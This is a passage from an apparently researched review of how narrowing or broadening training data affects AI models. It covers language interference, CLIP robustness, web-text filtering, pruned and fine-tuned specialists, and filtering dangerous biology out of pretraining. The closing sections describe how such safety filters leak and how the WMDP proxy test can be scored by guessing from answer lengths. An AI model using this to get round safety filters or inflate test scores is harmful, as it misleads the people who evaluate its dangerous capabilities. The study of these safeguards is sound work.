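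Adding languages hurt larger models less. According to the paper's formula, a developer can cover four times as many languages without hurting performance by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less data per language.

Making a model larger helps less if the amount of training data grows too. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image networks first on random labels and then mostly on a real task. Small networks never fully recovered, but large ones did. Harwani and Zheng also trained language models at three sizes, from 100 million to a billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more data. At every size, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English. The order of the data may not be the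 only cause, because the models that started with English had also seen more than twice as much of it.

An easy test can also hide interference in a large model. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training? (2026)* found that training on similar concepts together made each harder to learn. The effect almost disappeared in a model with 8 billion parameters, but it came back when the experimenters trained each concept with only its 20 closest neighbours. *To Mix or To Merge (2026)* studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces successful answers. A model trained on several domains did better than a mathematics-only model on 16 of 30 contest problems and worse on 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

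There is fairly good evidence that interference between languages shrinks as models grow, but little evidence that interference between subjects does. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern at 1 billion and 5 billion parameters, and none of these experiments used a model close to the size of today's largest.

### Which shortcuts narrowing removes

The X-ray problem comes from a misleading clue in the pooled data, not from limited model capacity, so a larger model would not necessarily solve it. The hospital where an X-ray was taken helps predict the diagnosis in that data, and a larger network can use that clue too. Large models tolerate a good deal of junk data, but junk data may not contain a consistent misleading clue like this one.

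Training on data from a single hospital removes that clue. This supports the predictability claim, but only where the developer can identify what is misleading the model. Compton and colleagues knew which hospital each image came from. They point out that the same problem could arise between departments of one hospital that use different scanners. A developer who narrowed the data to that hospital would then keep the shortcut without knowing it. Web text rarely has labels for every such difference.

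Narrowing can also create shortcuts. If a developer removed every scientific paper about viruses but kept the news stories, a model could learn that scientific prose is never about viruses, just as the digit network learned that green digits are never above 4. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Such a shortcut might not matter for a model that is supposed to know little virology, but it could matter for one that has to recognise a dangerous request written in technical language.

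Test data with the same gaps as the training data would not reveal the problem. In Banatt and colleagues' experiments, the images used to choose the best version of each network were missing the same classes as the training images. A developer who excludes a hospital's data or a type of document from training should therefore keep some of the excluded data for testing.

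## Experiments in which broader data made models better

Broader data improved models in some experiments, sometimes greatly, although pooling X-rays from two hospitals often made a network worse. Image models trained on varied pictures do better on unusual ones, mainly because they saw more unusual pictures in training. Large language models that train for long enough do better when trained on raw web text than on carefully filtered text. Both findings count against narrowing the training data, though neither comes from an experiment on safety.

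### Effective robustness

The best-studied image model is CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images to match each image to its own caption rather than to another image's. To classify a picture, a user has CLIP compare it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the closest match.

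Most earlier image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, mostly photographs, and they did much worse on sketches and paintings of the same objects. Even on ImageNet-V2, a test set that researchers built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, their accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 6 for CLIP models. Across seven test sets that differed from ImageNet in ways like these, CLIP narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other sets by up to 75%.

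Comparing raw accuracy under distribution shift can mislead, because a model that does better on ordinary images usually does better on unusual ones too. Researchers therefore use effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

To find the function β, they plot the two accuracies for many models trained on ImageNet. On a suitable scale the points lie close to a straight line, which they use as β. For example, a typical model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 63% on ImageNet-V2. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that got 69% on ImageNet-V2 would have an effective robustness of 6 points.

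### What made CLIP robust

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigated which of several differences between CLIP and earlier models made CLIP more robust to distribution shift. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size, because training on a random fraction of the same images lowers accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets but leaves the model on the same line relating the two.

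To test the role of language, they found the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. They then took 15 million Flickr images that do make CLIP more robust, trained a network on the images alone, and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP trained on the same Flickr images, and its effective robustness was similar.

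The wording of the phrases that users compare images with made no real difference either, since over a hundred variations did no more than mixing in random guesses would. Finally, several other methods that learn by matching pairs, as CLIP does, had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. The training distribution was the only explanation left, so Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the diversity of that distribution, but they never varied diversity on its own.

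Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quality Not Quantity* that the diversity of training data doesn't fully explain how well a model generalizes. They trained CLIP models on six collections, each with at least 5 million images, and no collection gave the best results on every test. Images from the photo agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the most robustness to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

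A model trained on equal parts of two collections had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each alone. This held even when the model was trained on all 30 million images from both, twice as many as either supplied. As the proportions changed, effective robustness moved smoothly from one collection's level to the other's. Adding images from the collection that produces less robust models therefore lowers effective robustness, although the extra images can still raise overall accuracy.

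### Familiar pictures or real generalization

Later work confirmed that the training distribution matters most but changed the explanation. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that using ImageNet as the ordinary test understates how good CLIP is at the kinds of images it trained on, which makes its accuracy on other tests look surprisingly high. When they used Flickr images as the ordinary test instead, models trained on ImageNet looked more robust than models trained on Flickr images.

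They solved this by predicting accuracy under distribution shift from two ordinary tests, one for each training distribution. The average advantage then fell from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and from 2.59 points to 0.77 for models trained on Flickr images. CLIP still recognises sketches better than an ImageNet classifier does, so the practical benefit remains. But that benefit seems to come from competence on a wider range of images, with little extra skill at handling unfamiliar ones.

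Two papers examined how much of CLIP's success on sketches comes from training on sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported that removing training images that closely resembled the test images barely reduced CLIP's performance, but this left millions of other drawings in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other artwork, and built a training set of 57 million photographs. They compared this set with two others of the same size.

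| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Narrowing the training data to photographs did not reduce accuracy on photographs, but it cut accuracy on artwork by more than half. The relative loss on artwork was about the same for datasets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not prevent it.

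Training on a wider range of image styles can help a model recognise a style it has never seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount of training data roughly constant and varied the styles. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of sketches. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and crude doodles raised this to 30.1%, even though the model had seen no sketches. A model that also trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%, so the other styles supplied about two-fifths of the total improvement over the photograph model.

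Partial coverage was less useful. Adding sketches of some objects slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of others, to 28.1%, when the test also offered the first group as possible answers. This is a much milder version of the collapse Banatt and colleagues found. Adding sketches of objects outside the test raised accuracy to 36.9%. A model trained on doodles of some objects recognised about half of new doodles of those objects, but under 2% of doodles of other objects. The network processed doodles largely separately from other images, so what it learned from those images did not carry over to doodles.

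CLIP's robustness was also uneven in other tests. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ten kinds of visual variation. The CLIP models were more robust on six, including unusual colours and textures, but less robust when the object was in an odd pose or only partly visible.

These studies varied how objects look while keeping the objects much the same. A developer who narrows by subject can still keep that kind of variety. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) limited the task to 100 kinds of object and drew 2.4 million training images of them from four collections. An ordinary classifier trained on these images was about as robust on that task as a CLIP model trained on 400 million. This is encouraging for specialist models, provided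 the developer can foresee which variations will matter.

### Filtered and unfiltered web text

Language-model developers usually filter web text heavily before pretraining to remove spam, fragments and repetition. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that aggressive filtering could make a language model worse at many tasks, possibly because the filter's measure of quality was only a rough proxy for usefulness.

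In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with unlimited computing power should filter data at all. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | Documents it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | Those containing words such as "the" and "with" at least twice | 50.4% |
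| Repetition | Those without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Those that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Those from RefinedWeb that also pass a quality classifier and a check for duplicates | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters on all six versions, varying the length of training. Long runs went through the same text many times. They scored each model by its average prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. The test text came from three cleaned collections, which gave the filtered versions an advantage because they resembled it more.

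At 15 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on text from the four looser filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on text from any of the five filters, given enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The largest model trained on unfiltered text had the best result overall. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

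The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may be too few for any large model. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave that filter 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had kept, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then made the data worse. In one experiment they invented 10,000 words by stringing together random letters, and added documents made of these words in random order. In another they added web pages, each with its words shuffled. In the most extreme mixture, shuffled pages outnumbered intact ones by eight to one.

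Random words and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. As the models grew, the harm from random words shrank towards zero, and shuffled pages began to improve performance. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme beat the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, and the most extreme one was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are connected.

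The one lasting drawback they found was that models trained with many shuffled pages were no better at predicting the first word of a document than models trained without them. At the first word, there is no earlier text to distinguish a normal page from a shuffled one. The advantage returns a few words later, once there is enough text to do so.

### Why bad data may do no harm

Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model. Suppose that the data mixes several tasks, some useful and some junk, and that the inputs for each are so distinct that a model can always tell them apart. The data then contains ρ independent patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σρ, where a pattern is stronger if it is common or has large effects. A model of rank r has room for r patterns. Its lowest possible error is:

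noise + the sum of σ² over the patterns that do not fit

The model keeps the strongest patterns it has room for. If three patterns have squared strengths of 5, 3 and 1, a model with room for two drops the weakest and has an extra error of 1. If the weakest pattern is the useful one, the model has learned junk instead. A model with room for all three has no extra error. This fits the finding that junk hurts small models and not large ones. But this explanation assumes unlimited data, so it can't account for why shuffled pages made large models better.

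Text that is wrong in a plausible way is a different matter, since a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will presumably learn that. A second model covers this case. Let p be the share of relevant training examples with the right answer, and let w and c be the shares of wrong and correct examples that a filter keeps. The filter lowers the model's loss by:

−log(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

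This is positive only if w is smaller than c. Suppose 90% of examples are right. A filter that keeps 50% of the right examples and 10% of the wrong ones raises the model's probability of the right answer from 90% to about 98%. If the filter keeps only 2% of the right examples and 10% of the wrong ones, the probability falls to about 64%. A very strict filter can do harm by discarding nearly everything correct on some subject.

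Mohri and colleagues estimated how much of the web is wrong by having a language model judge pages that matched exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. In every subject, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The researchers call this a brief check, and the ratio could be lower in subjects that attract deliberate misinformation.

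### The computing it would take

Unfiltered text outperforms filtered text only after a lot of training. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the data. A sample of 2 billion tokens took three passes and one of 10 billion took ten, so 15 times as much text required roughly 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million parameters, the largest sample never seemed likely to catch up with RefinedWeb.

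Mohri and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to help extrapolate these trends to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They did the calculation in two ways, fixing either the number of training tokens per parameter at 600 or the number of passes over the data at four. Both suggested that the unfiltered pool would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

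The trends fit the data closely, but the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested. The forecast also covers only RefinedWeb, and a stricter or better filter might keep its advantage longer.

For now, filtering still helps. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can produce a better model than one pass over unfiltered text ten times its size. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examines this finding for German, where developers have much less text to filter.

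*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared several blends of filtered and unfiltered text. Using all the unfiltered text once beat repeating the strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either. Repetition worsened results more for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, than for the ordinary models that Mohri and colleagues used. Strict filtering leaves less text and forces more repetition, so it could be less attractive for mixture-of-experts models.

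### Quality filters and safety filters

These results weaken the argument for specialist models that leaving out other domains frees capacity for the target domain. A large model appears to have spare capacity even when its training data includes gibberish, but a small model does not. Mini-Enedina, the model of transmission shafts, is in the size range where filtering tended to give better results.

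These experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of removing a dangerous subject. The five filters remove poor writing on every subject and discard between half and 98% of the text. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filters discarded far less, so their effect on the model's other abilities depends on whether the missing documents taught something it needs elsewhere. Only experiments with subject-specific filters can test that.

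Average prediction loss is also a poor guide to safety, because it improves when a model gets better at predicting dangerous text and, like average accuracy, can hide rare failures. The shuffled pages also give reason for caution about the misuse claim, because if models can learn from scrambled text, they may also learn from the fragments and passing mentions that a safety filter misses.

Quality filtering may make it harder to predict when a model is right. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine data mixtures. Strict filtering for educational text preserved or improved accuracy on science questions, but it weakened the link between how confident a model was and how often it was right. Users rely on that link to decide which answers to check. However, the study compared average confidence with accuracy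 across whole tests, so a model could do well on this measure and still be overconfident about individual answers.

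## Attempts to build a strong specialist model

A developer who wants a specialist model can train it only on data from its domain, mix that data into broad pretraining, fine-tune a general model, or cut down a general model. Only the first method narrows the training data. With the other three, the specialist keeps much of what it learned from broad training.

### A task that networks learn only with easier ones

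Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task on which the first route fails completely. The task uses parity, which is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. In each simple subtask, the network must compute the parity of a few fixed positions in a string of random bits, and it has to learn from labelled examples which positions count. In a combined subtask, it must compute the parity of the positions from all the simple subtasks together. Extra bits at the front of the string indicate which subtask to solve.

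In the string 10110100, for example, subtask A might cover positions 1, 3 and 6, which hold three ones, so its answer is 1. Subtask B might cover positions 2, 4 and 7, which hold a single one, so its answer is also 1. The combined subtask covers all six positions, which hold four ones, so its answer is 0. A network that can already solve A and B can find this more easily by taking the parity of their two answers, which is also 0.

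The string in the experiment had 64 random bits. Each of the four simple subtasks used four positions, so the combined subtask covered 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of all five subtasks, and 27 of them learned the combined one within two billion examples, most with fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined subtask alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though their training included five times as many examples of it.

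Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, so its errors provide almost no signal for training. The simple subtasks let the network find the positions four at a time. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. For the combined subtask, the network then only has to compute the parity of four answers it already has.

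Under this explanation, a network should need one layer to compute the four answers and another to combine them. Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, but 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also succeeded. The broader data must therefore also help in some other way, which Michaud and colleagues do not explain.

They call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Parity is close to the worst case. Someone who partly understands chemistry makes fewer mistakes than someone who knows none. The same is presumably true of a network, so training on chemistry alone would at least make progress.

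### What a specialist gets from broad training

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) found a milder dependence in less artificial data. They trained models to predict moves in chess games without any checks, which are attacks on the king that the player must answer at once. They then tested the models on the first check in unfamiliar games. Among the legal replies, the models' top choice was the move actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games.

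The models lacked the rule that a player in check must respond to it. One model read games containing checks but was never trained to predict the replies, and it put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check. Once training on replies began, models like this learned the rule with less than 1% of the data that a new model needs, or 3–7.5% counting a short restart phase. An arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the saving came from knowledge of chess and not just from starting with a trained network.

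Practice on one narrow skill did not improve related skills in the same way. Training on replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked, raised the probability of a legal reply to such checks from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal reply fell from 39% to 35%. A specialist trained on one skill may therefore be no better at a closely related one. General progress, however, also prepares a model for subjects withheld from its training, and learning them takes less training as the model improves, which is a concern for developers who withhold data for safety.

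Unlike chess skills, which build on one another, unrelated facts only compete for a model's capacity. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, using a small network and two invented phonebooks of 80,000 entries each. They first trained the network on both books, then made two copies and trained each on a different book. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they had no entries in common, accuracy was highest if shared training took up 20–40% of the training budget, and it fell to zero as that share grew, because one network could not hold both books. With twice the budget, copies made early in training memorised their books perfectly.

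Seto and colleagues sorted web text into 16 groups by content and trained a specialist on each. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists with no shared training did much worse than a single general model trained on everything, but about 40 billion tokens of shared training was enough for them to match it. For a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the researchers' formula gave the best split as 340 billion for shared training and about 24 billion for each specialist. On five specialised collections, including legal and medical texts, these specialists had on average 9% lower perplexity than the general model, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

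At 125 million parameters, the best specialists had no shared training. Seto and colleagues think this is because even a single group contained more than enough data for models that small, which fits the theoretical prediction that data from other domains stops helping once target data is plentiful. But the amount of shared training needed before splitting becomes worthwhile rises with model size, and even specialists with 1.3 billion parameters are tiny by current standards.

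A company with a small collection of domain data can instead mix it into pretraining from the start, as 1–5% of the text, and then fine-tune on the same collection. In tests on chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, billion-parameter models trained this way predicted domain text better than models given ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, and they lost less of their general knowledge. On proofs, such a model outperformed one three times its size that was trained on the domain data only during fine-tuning.

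The models could train on a collection of 300 million tokens more than 30 times and still benefit. With only 3 million tokens, long training runs made them memorise the collection and predict new text worse. The method looks like a very good way to build a specialist, but it hardly narrows the training data, because at least 95% of the pretraining text is still general.

### Pruning and distillation

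Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, and the developer usually retrains what is left. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", including the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. Either method could turn a general model into a small specialist without repeating its broad training.

Michaud and colleagues first compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch on handwritten digits. They started with a network of 2,400 hidden neurons that recognised all ten digits, and wanted a small one that recognised even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning gave smaller networks from fewer examples than the other two methods. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only pruned networks reached 97% consistently.

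They then did the same for predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. For comparison, they trained new models on Python alone and distilled others from a general model with 8 billion parameters. The pruned models needed much less data to reach the same accuracy at the same size. This comparison excludes the data used to train Llama-3.2-1B, which is fair for a developer who can download a general model but gives little indication of which method takes the fewest resources overall.

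After some retraining, deleting neurons from Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the ones estimated to matter least for Python. Llama's knowledge of Python is apparently spread across the network, and its knowledge of everything else probably is too. A developer who keeps only the parts that matter for Python therefore can't assume that this removes the model's other knowledge.

The parity networks showed the same problem. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a network to keep one combined subtask, a little retraining could often restore some of its ability to solve another. In the example they describe, penalizing unneeded connections before pruning removed the second ability permanently. They did not test the pruned digit and Python models outside those models' domains, and nobody has shown that the Python models, though efficient, are safer.

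In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pruned models with models trained from scratch, counting the data used before pruning as well as after. They trained a general model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of the model, and trained what remained on 50 billion more tokens. They also trained models of the reduced size from scratch, some on only the last 50 billion tokens and some on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge for four of the eight pruning variants they tried.

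| What the pruning removes | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers (Minitron width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels within layers (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Pruned models always beat models trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, but they beat those trained on 250 billion in only five of the eight variants. Pruning's advantage was clearest when it removed individual weights, which doesn't make a network run faster on ordinary hardware. Even over models trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, the advantage nearly disappeared when pruning removed about 80% of the model.

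Comparing runs on equal amounts of data also slightly favors pruning. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so when pruning removes whole layers or channels, the long run from scratch uses almost 40% less compute than the full pruning route. All this training used general web text, so the results are about making a model small rather than narrow. They suggest that pruning is mainly a shortcut for people who already have a good general model.

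### Deleting experts

The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many small subnetworks called experts. If these specialise by subject, they are a more natural target for pruning than individual neurons.

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) deleted experts from an open-weight Qwen model that had 256 per layer. He kept those that contributed most on sample text that was 70% coding and 30% general, and did not retrain the model. He tested its coding on two standard sets of Python problems.

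| Experts kept | HumanEval+ problems solved | MBPP+ problems solved | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| Half | 89.6% | 72.8% | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 65.9% | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half its experts removed, the model did as well as before on one set of problems and slightly worse on the other, while its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. A developer of a narrow model wants this pattern, but Michaud and colleagues did not look for it in their Python experiment.

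Choosing experts at random ruined both this model and one from Google's Gemma family. This seems to contradict the finding that random pruning works about as well as targeted pruning. The results probably differ because experts are more specialised than neurons, and because Jha tested his models without the retraining that can repair a bad choice. The best selection method for Qwen was not the best for Gemma, which solved 12.8 percentage points fewer problems with it than with a rival method.

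Perplexity is an unreliable measure of what a pruned model can do. When pruned to a quarter of its experts, the Qwen model had slightly lower perplexity on code than when pruned to half, but it solved far fewer problems. Similarly, high perplexity on general chat doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of any particular dangerous subject.

A developer can also shrink a model without deleting experts, by storing each weight with fewer bits. Jha found that the full model stored this way was never worse at coding than a pruned model of the same size, as long as the full model kept at least three bits per weight.

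Other domains give similar results. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) removed half the experts from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Its average translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose which experts to remove using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, but translation into Russian, Spanish and Mandarin held up just as well.

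Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned four models for biomedical use. Moderate pruning preserved their usefulness in that domain without making them less truthful, but their usefulness and factual reliability on general questions fell quickly. A specialist like this may make up an answer to an unfamiliar question, which makes it less predictable than if it refused.

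Whether such pruning reduces misuse depends on the model's domain. A translation model might work without most of its biology knowledge, but a biomedical model presumably keeps much of its dual-use knowledge because its users need it.

Michaud and colleagues connect these methods to an open question about what makes general models good. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the few that a specialist needs. If its competence comes from one unified method of reasoning, an equally strong specialist may need nearly all of the model. The experiments with experts partly support the first view for coding and translation. But even the specialist with half its experts kept all the parts that every token passes through, and those parts may account for much of its general competence.

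### Gains and side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on domain data can make a small general model much better. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) set out to build a German medical model that a hospital could run on its own computers. They used a classifier to pick 7.3 million medical documents out of 428 million German web pages, and trained three general models further on them. This weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the team blended each model's weights with those of the original.

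One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, has about 7 billion parameters. Specialisation raised its average score on four medical tests from 59.1% to 65.3%, about halfway to the 71.9% scored by an unspecialised model with 24 billion parameters. Another language model also judged the two models' answers to medical questions side by side. The small model won 9% of these comparisons before specialisation and 31% afterwards, so it still lost most of them.

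After specialisation, the small models also made fewer false or overconfident statements, which supports the predictability claim, but their answers became wordier. Two other problems would not have shown up in test scores alone. A second 7-billion-parameter model, from the company Mistral, mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers after the extra training, up from 12 before it. The specialised version of the 24-billion-parameter model lost to the original in side-by-side comparisons, even though it scored three points higher on the medical tests.

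A specialist can also beat much larger general models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RedOne*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, on tasks such as choosing hashtags and working out what users are searching for. Its average score on a test of eight such tasks rose from 52.9 to 66.9, while the best general model they tested scored 62.2. However, some of the same researchers had built the test. The general models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the lead may not have lasted. On one of the eight tasks, inferring a user's gender, the specialist's score fell from 88 to 70.

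RedOne was trained on a mix of general and social-media data. To test whether the mix mattered, the researchers withheld all training examples for three social-media tasks. Models trained on both kinds of data tended to do better on those tasks than models trained on social-media data alone, especially at larger sizes. This is direct evidence that narrowing can hurt performance inside the target domain, on tasks the developer did not think to include. The researchers say the effect needs further study.

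### Where specialists lead and where general models do

Martin and colleagues report that general language models now outperform smaller dedicated translation systems. In their own tests, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.942 on one set of texts and 0.830 on another, while NLLB-200, a dedicated system with 3.3 billion parameters, scored 0.918 and 0.784.

That comparison is unfair because the models differ in size, but a third model helps separate the effect of size from that of breadth. TranslateGemma, a broadly pretrained model that Google fine-tuned for translation, has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 0.945 and 0.852. It beat the dedicated system, NLLB-200, which is similar in size, and slightly beat the larger general model. NLLB-200 is several years older and covers about 200 languages, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Still, the result fits Drexler's argument that a translator benefits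 from knowing about the world.

Protein structure prediction is the best-known field where models trained only on domain data perform best. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures, without the web text used to train general language models. Text contains little information about where each atom of a protein sits, so training on it gives a general model no great advantage. AlphaFold's developers also designed the network around the geometry of molecules, and a developer of general models can't tailor a network to every subject in this way.

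Text models may also benefit from this kind of design. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models from scratch on single domains such as web text, code or school mathematics. For each domain they adjusted the activation functions, the simple curves that transform a network's intermediate values. The adjusted networks learned better than standard ones on all seven datasets. The change raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points in models trained on a single type of mathematics question, but by only 1.3 points in a model trained on all types.

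Networks adjusted for mathematics did worse than standard ones when trained on language, so a specialist designed this way is harder to reuse if its task changes. The models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and no one yet knows whether their advantage in mathematics holds at the sizes where general models now lead.

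## Language models trained without documents on dangerous biology

In August 2025 two teams reported training general language models without documents on a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed biology with possible weapons uses. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject and left their knowledge of most other subjects about the same. However, the first team found that a filtered model can use the missing facts when a prompt supplies them, and neither team directly measured how dangerous its models were.

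### What the filters removed and what replaced it

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of a public test had labelled as close to dangerous knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers, and a second check for relevance left a list of 6,178 terms. The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. It flagged about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents (8.42%).

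The second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads only the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. Half of the last 50 billion also came from the web, and the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and worked examples of following instructions. In the first phase, the two main filters are identical and discard every document the keyword list flags. In the second phase, the strong filter still does this, which removes 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, and removes 4.96%.

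All the models trained on the same number of tokens to keep the comparison fair. For the filtered models, the discarded text was mostly replaced by repetition, with slightly more than one pass through what remained. In the second phase, the weak filter also substituted documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant, so the weakly filtered model presumably trained on some extra harmless biology in place of the dangerous kind.

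Using both filtering stages throughout would add only 0.83% to the computing needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues chose crude filters because they preferred discarding harmless text to missing dangerous text. On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. That share must be lower on the open web, where such documents are rarer. The classifier also discarded anything it rated more than about 1% likely to be relevant. The documents it removed included an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

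### A test that rewarded guessing

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test (WMDP) to measure what the models had failed to learn. Experts wrote its 1,273 questions, each with four answer choices, to test knowledge that is harmless in itself but that someone with dangerous knowledge would probably have. One is about why historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks.

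A model can do well on this test without the knowledge it is meant to measure. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three large language models given the answer choices without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A score of 45% from a filtered model could therefore reflect either some remaining knowledge of virology or only skill at guessing from the answer choices.

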